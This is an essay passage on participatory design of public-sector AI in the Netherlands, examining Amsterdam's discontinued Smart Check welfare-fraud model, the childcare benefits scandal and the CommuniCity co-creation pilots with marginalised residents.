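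The residents may also never agree. A fraud investigator and a benefit recipient can understand each other and still want different things from a risk model. Ghebreab's proposal is more realistic because he describes a continuing cycle of learning and does not promise a final consensus. This also means that engineers cannot wait for the cycle to finish, and that a city needs votes, rights and courts to settle the remaining disagreements.

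### Would co-creation have prevented the benefits scandal?

The childcare benefits scandal is Ghebreab's main example of what goes wrong when institutions build AI by themselves. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had used nationality, recorded as Dutch or not Dutch, as an indicator in a model that scored benefit applications for risk. It judged this discriminatory. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

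Parents on a design panel would probably have objected to the nationality field, since seeing what is wrong with it takes no technical training, but their objection would have helped only if the tax office had listened. They would have had less influence over the harsh legislation that a parliamentary inquiry also blamed in 2020. Under that law, a small mistake could oblige parents to repay the whole benefit. Fairer selection would have spread this harm more evenly, but it would not have reduced it for the families who were still caught.

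Amsterdam's own attempt to build a fair fraud model is one test of how likely an agency is to listen, because the city did consult the people affected. It began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check scored applications for social assistance and flagged those an investigator should examine, which can mean requests for bank records or an unannounced home visit. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city says it consulted the Civic AI Lab, among others. The journalists quote Ghebreab as an outside expert rather than one of the model's makers, and he warned them that training on past investigations would bring in "historic biases".

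#### What the benefit recipients advised

In the autumn of 2021, about two years into the work, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city platform, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the use of personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. The council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

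The city took out age and some other variables, and carried on.

#### What the tests and the pilot measured

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the model and results that the city supplied. The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on all groups, so it compared the share of each group that the model flagged by mistake. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. It treated Dutch applicants worse by another common measure, the share of flagged people who had done nothing that warranted investigation, which was 39.6 per cent for the Dutch and 33.3 per cent for the non-Dutch.

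The team then gave past cases different weights in training depending on whether the person had a Western nationality. This removed most of the gap by nationality but widened the gap between parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, objected that it also did not guarantee fairness for combinations of traits, such as women with a migration background. Differential fairness addresses this problem, and *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers have extended it to wrongful flags. But the estimates would have been rough because there were few cases for each combination.

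In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. A threshold set too low may have caused the extra investigations, but the reversal is harder to explain. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in machine learning, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and Smart Check is a good example.

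The account on the city's platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to it, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version deserves more weight because they published the counts behind it, although the city could not fully reproduce its own data for them. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination, so the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* now lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the old claim that it can judge applications better than staff.

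#### What the council could not decide

The council had asked for the same outcome twenty months earlier. Its members saw the danger before the pilot exposed anyone to it, which supports Ghebreab's belief that affected people notice what institutions miss. But the city treated their advice as a list of variables to remove. A tax office convinced it was fighting fraud could have done the same, deleting the nationality field and keeping everything else. So his certainty that co-creation would have led to fewer problems makes sense only if the people consulted can also stop a project.

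Smart Check was not full co-creation either, because the city had chosen fraud detection before it asked anyone. Council members and other advocates would have started from the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and the city's distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply.

Stopping the model also sent applications back to caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that her group had always said the existing process was discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

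## Building technology with marginalised communities

Amsterdam had worked on Smart Check for about two years before it showed the plan to benefit recipients. CommuniCity, an EU-funded project in which Ghebreab's research group took part, aimed to involve people before anyone had decided what to build. It ran from September 2022 to September 2025, with Amsterdam, Helsinki and Porto as its core cities. Developers were meant to make technology together with marginalised groups, such as refugees, isolated elderly people and adults who read poorly. Some pilots used AI, and others used virtual reality or ordinary apps.

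### How a pilot came about

*Innovative Solutions (AI and XR) Responding to the Needs of Cities* (Di Pino, Sidani and Pavicic, 2024) describes the steps of a pilot. A city published a problem, called a challenge, and invited developers to propose solutions. A jury picked the winners, who developed and tested their technology with residents. The partners then evaluated the process and the product and recorded what they had learned. A pilot lasted about six months. In the third round, a developer could receive up to €12,500 (Amsterdam Smart City, *Open call*), or about €2,100 a month, which is less than the wage of one full-time developer.

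Accounts differ on who defined the challenges for CommuniCity. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes the project as first involving local communities in defining them. Di Pino and colleagues write that each city identified them. In Gebruiker Centraal's *Communicity*, the project manager, Adeeb Sidani, said the team had chosen the themes with marginalised communities, municipal departments and associations. However much influence residents had, the format partly determined the solutions, because a call to technology developers brings in proposals for technology whatever the problem is.

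The project planned to run 100 pilots. *Uniting Europe’s Voices for Urban Innovation*, by SPI, a Portuguese partner in the project, puts the final total at 101 in 19 cities. Government Technology's *How Manchester is reimagining public services through community-led tech* gives 60 for all three rounds, but that figure almost certainly covers only the third. The first round had 13 pilots and the second had 25, with five in Amsterdam each time, which leaves 63 for the third. CommuniCity's *Catalogue of Tools Part II* covers 59 completed pilots from that round. The other four may not have finished, or the partners may have counted differently.

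### Two pilots in Amsterdam

Refugees who receive a residence permit have to go through an integration process with the municipality. Their caseworkers mostly speak Dutch, while the refugees often speak Arabic or Tigrinya. Interpreters are expensive, take time to arrange and sometimes make mistakes. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the plan is for the company Switch AI to build software that recognises speech, translates it and speaks the translation aloud during the conversation.

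A mistake at any of these steps carries over to the next. If each step handled a hypothetical 95 per cent of sentences correctly and the errors were independent, only 86 per cent (0.95³) would come out right. Neither speaker is likely to notice the errors, because neither understands the other's language. Such errors may be tolerable in small talk, but not when a caseworker is explaining a deadline.

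Kim, Kalender and colleagues (2025) report in *The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development* that the team in one unnamed CommuniCity pilot concluded that technology alone could not provide the language support people needed. Too much depended on that support, and the language gap was too wide. CommuniCity deserves credit for letting a team reach that conclusion, but a team that applies for a technology grant has little reason to expect that outcome.

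In the other pilot, Garage2020, working with the youth care organisation Levvel, planned to test a robot called FLOo in the homes of parents with intellectual disabilities. The robot would offer support at any hour and without judgement, to help parents manage more by themselves and feel better about their parenting. Three families already in Levvel's care would take part, and the developers would adapt the robot to each family. FLOo grew out of earlier research with such families. In *Go With the FLOo*, Cardinaal, Strugar Kolesnik and colleagues (2024) discuss how they tailored creative research methods to parents with intellectual disabilities and their children under 12.

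By working with three families, a developer can learn that the robot speaks too fast for one mother or gets in the way at another family's bedtime. This is close to what Ghebreab means by AI made with people. The developer learns much less about what would help the other 23,000 to 46,000 Dutch parents whom openresearch.amsterdam counts in this group, many of whom may not have a care organisation to introduce them to a developer.

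### Where the pilots ran into trouble

Kim and colleagues, who include Ghebreab, wrote their paper because they found it hard to describe the pilots' difficulties in the usual language of software projects. University of Amsterdam researchers had observed the preparations for the first two rounds, and the team also read the project's public documents. Kim and colleagues chose the image of a spider weaving a web between clouds. The clouds are the people and communities involved and the natural resources that AI uses. The spider is the AI and the work of making it. Its threads are information and trust, and the web is the support that results. The weather stands for surrounding conditions such as poverty, racism and the need to earn money.

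Kim and colleagues recommend that developers first spend time with one community, then bring in others, and reconsider what the problem is each time a new group joins. Because people and circumstances keep changing, the work is never finished, so they want developers to treat AI "as a practice, rather than a product".

One platform aimed to get more girls into sport by helping them organise games. Its makers assumed that girls wanted to play and only lacked a way to arrange it, so they ignored the possibility that boys had better facilities. The makers of a translation app for refugees needed revenue to keep going, and earning it took priority over spending time with refugees. Another team found that homeless participants struggled to concentrate on digital devices because of the stress they lived under. A fourth team discovered that its target group wanted something else, dropped its plan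 and started again, which is what co-creation should make possible.

The framework prompts developers to ask who is missing and who will maintain the result. For example, Kim and colleagues point out that families, teachers and friends were not involved in a pilot that used virtual reality games to teach young people social and emotional skills. But calling everything difficult "weather" hides who is responsible for it. A developer cannot end homelessness in six months. However, the people who designed and funded CommuniCity decided on the six-month limit and the lack of support afterwards, and they could have decided otherwise. Kim and colleagues offer the model as a tool for reflection and leave practical guidelines to later research.

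### What is left when the money runs out

*The Challenge of Co-Creation* (Khutsishvili, Pavicic and Combé, 2024), written by staff of the University of Amsterdam and the City of Amsterdam, gives the clearest account of how participants can lose out. In one pilot, elderly people liked a technology that made them more independent, but would have to give it back when the test period ended. In another, young people who had been in contact with the law helped to improve a platform that then proved too expensive for the city department involved.

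Project staff generally thought they should warn participants in advance that a pilot was an experiment. Khutsishvili and colleagues observed that people in need did not always take in the warning. They kept hoping for a real solution and could end up disillusioned. Some participants valued the experience for its own sake and spoke of helping people and working towards a higher goal. That is a good reason to invite volunteers, but it does not justify taking a useful device away from someone who depends on it.

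This is a serious objection to co-creating through pilots. Developers gain experience, researchers gain material and cities gain ideas, while the people with the least to spare give their time and may get nothing lasting in return. *The Challenge of Co-Creation* defends the arrangement on the grounds that others with similar needs may benefit later. That depends on someone paying for the next stage, and *How can tech providers match their solutions to the needs*, a report that draws on CommuniCity pilots, calls funding a recurring bottleneck that the project could not solve.

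Some work did continue. Manchester, which joined for the third round, tested the Finnish app Commu to help organisations that provide food to people in poverty. According to Government Technology, a local food partnership planned to keep working with the app's developers for another six months. Cities could make this more common by deciding before a pilot who will pay if it succeeds, and by letting participants keep whatever works.

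### What the evaluation covered

Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences studied how co-creation went in practice. Its June 2025 impact analysis for CommuniCity combined interviews, field observations and a questionnaire that designers and developers filled in. The researchers looked at five practices:

- involving the community from the beginning and at every stage
- meeting the community where it is
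- working with intermediaries
- making expectations explicit
- leaving room for adaptation

They examined where the developers had followed these practices, where they had not, and how that affected the design and outcome of the pilots.

The analysis covers only the first two rounds. The third, which included about 60 per cent of all the pilots, took place too close to the end of the project for a proper study. The researchers instead turned their findings into a set of cards that prompted third-round teams to reflect on their work. CommuniCity's *Principles of ethical and inclusive engagement* presents the cards along with advice such as removing barriers to participation and allowing flexible timelines and budgets. Such flexibility is hard to offer when the grant is small and the end date is fixed.

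It was reasonable to skip a rushed analysis, and the decision put the lessons to use while pilots were still running. But the study is mainly about how the makers experienced co-creation. Neither the study nor a count of completed pilots can establish whether residents' lives improved. To test the translation software, researchers could have asked refugees after each meeting what they had to do next, then compared the answers of those who had used the software, those who had an interpreter and those who had no help. This test would have fitted into six months, but lasting effects, for example on the parents who used FLOo, would have taken longer to observe.

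Nearly all of this evidence also comes from organisations that took part in the project. They have been open about failures, which makes their criticism credible. SPI's statement that the solutions "continue to create impact beyond the project's duration" is harder to accept because SPI gives no figures.

### Finding people whom a community trusts

Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam that the most challenging part of CommuniCity was making contact with "ambassadors", trusted people who can link developers to a community, and then taking them seriously and earning their trust. A project then has to keep them involved as full partners. He warned that institutions can damage trust if they try to close a gap with citizens without understanding what is going on in their communities. He said scientists should arrive humbly and ask what they can learn.

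Ghebreab used his own history with Amsterdam's municipality as an example. It first knew him as an involved Eritrean Dutch citizen who helped manage the integration and participation of refugees. It did not learn that he worked at the university until he asked it to address inequality through AI and join the Civic AI Lab. He believes he won its trust through his connections to communities the city found hard to reach, not through his work as a scientist.

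The story shows that such a relationship develops slowly and depends on one person's years of voluntary work, which another city can't copy the way it could copy an app. This is a problem for a project that wanted other cities to replicate its results. The story is also about an institution learning to trust an intermediary, which doesn't mean that a community trusts him. An intermediary who gets on well with officials may lose standing among people who have reason to fear them.

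One way to save time is to work with organisations that already have a community's trust. In *Toward Just Smart Cities*, a paper for a technology ethics conference in November 2024, Kalender, Sileno and Ghebreab propose community arts organisations for this role. They worry about "pseudo-participation", in which a city asks people to respond to a solution it has already chosen. They instead adopt Design Justice, an approach in which the community leads and the designer facilitates. They turn its principles into questions about why a team is designing something, who takes part and how. These include whether the design accounts for the designer's blind spots and whether the team reports back to the community.

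Kalender and colleagues argue that arts organisations could help with all three because they have long worked within communities. They name WORM in Rotterdam and the Dutch art spaces OT301, W139 and Framer Framed as possible partners. They also suggest methods such as the Theatre of the Oppressed, which the Brazilian director Augusto Boal based on Freire's ideas. Audience members take part in the performance and try out ways to resist an injustice. A scene set at a benefits office, for example, may draw out residents who would have nothing to say about a diagram of a data system.

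The proposal is plausible, but it rests on a literature review and examples and has not been tested in the pilots. Kalender and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee the social benefits of community art. Many arts organisations also rely on public subsidies, which could make them reluctant to tell a city to drop its plans.

#### Whom an intermediary speaks for

Manchester's council worked much as Ghebreab recommends. Government Technology's account, which gives the council's side, describes three pilots in Longsight, a poor neighbourhood with many community organisations. For a pilot on access to culture, the team held workshops with Better We, a local organisation that residents trusted, and paid it for its work. The council also paid workshop participants, which answers part of the objection that co-creation exploits people's time.

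Another of the Longsight pilots shows a different risk, that a product meant for residents is redesigned around the needs of intermediaries. The team had designed a platform to help residents find support with poverty. Community organisations told the team that they struggled to share knowledge and keep track of one another's services, and raised doubts about whether the platform would last. The team then changed it to help the organisations direct residents to support. That may well have been an improvement, since someone in trouble might prefer to ask a person than search a website. But a resident who avoids these organisations, perhaps because a neighbour works at one, would have lost out.

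Intermediaries are unelected and a community rarely has a single opinion, so an intermediary may not represent everyone in it. Developers can reduce this problem by using several intermediaries who don't depend on one another, and by checking what they say with residents who have no ties to them. The Commu team visited more than 20 organisations, which guards against one dominant voice but leaves out people who don't belong to any of those organisations.

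### When residents want to say no

Even a good intermediary cannot give people the power to refuse a technology. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports on a survey completed by 331 Amsterdam residents and workshops with 30 people, mainly elderly residents and representatives of youth organisations. Between 94 and 96 per cent of respondents found air quality sensors in public spaces acceptable, but they widely rejected facial recognition in residential areas. They wanted to be able to opt out of surveillance without losing access to public space. A third did not know the GDPR, the European data protection law that gives them some of the rights they wanted.

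Participants also found some uses of technology unacceptable whatever their benefits, including centralised monitoring with sensors or cameras in private or semi-private spaces. In Porto, however, a CommuniCity pilot placed sensors in elderly people's homes and used AI to learn their normal movements, so that care workers could spot possible health problems from a distance. Sidani called the sensors non-invasive and said the pilot had stayed with him. The cases differ, since someone who wants help at home may gladly accept a sensor that a healthy neighbour would resent. But this makes individual consent more important, because a community cannot consent on behalf of the person who has to live with the device.

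Consent is even harder when people depend on the organisation asking for it. A refugee who has to meet a caseworker may not dare to reject the translation software. A parent involved with youth care may fear that turning down a robot will look uncooperative. Developers could offer a human alternative of equal quality and keep refusals out of the person's file. Without these safeguards, participation can make a system appear more welcome than it is.

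Fontes and Jansen also cite recent evaluations, according to which Amsterdam has often involved citizens late, to consult them or to legitimise a plan. This limits citizens' influence on how the city designs and uses AI systems, as it did with Smart Check.

A recent experiment suggests that affected people could do more than comment on a finished plan. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to judge a credit rating model. The participants first explained fairness in their own words. The researchers then showed them eight existing measures and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check, with a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

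One participant's measure was how often the model recognised good credit risks among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. Others could set rules for the process itself, for instance that gender must not count. The researchers recruited people through a university, and no bank had to act on the results, so the study shows only that people can set criteria when they get enough help. Still, a council of benefit recipients could use the same method before a pilot, and the city could promise to stop if the model exceeded the council's limits.

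### A longer project with people who distrust government

URRRRRban, the project on city policy that Ghebreab joined in 2025, allows more time for co-creation. Mascha van der Voort of the University of Twente leads the project, and the Dutch Research Council funds it. According to the University of Amsterdam, Ghebreab and Aida Kalender will lead the work on AI with citizens and communities that have little trust in government.

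The project lasts six years, compared with six months for a CommuniCity pilot. This gives researchers a chance to build relationships before they propose a technology, and to repair or abandon what doesn't work. According to LAB42, the university's AI hub, the partners include The Code to Change, a community-minded organisation represented by Iffat Rose Gill. It is involved from the start and contributes knowledge about digital inclusion and supporting underrepresented groups. The Civic AI Lab will bring organisations together with marginalised communities to discuss digital technology.

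These plans come from the project's announcement. URRRRRban was still at an early stage in late 2026, with six years to run. The longer timeline avoids one weakness of CommuniCity, but does not by itself give participants a say over the budget or the right to stop a system.

The focus on distrust also carries a risk. Parents whom the tax office falsely accused of fraud have good reason to distrust the government, and an AI tool that made them more trusting without changing how agencies treat them would leave them worse protected. Surveys of trust would therefore be a poor measure of success. A better measure would be how often an agency changed or dropped a plan because of what these communities said.
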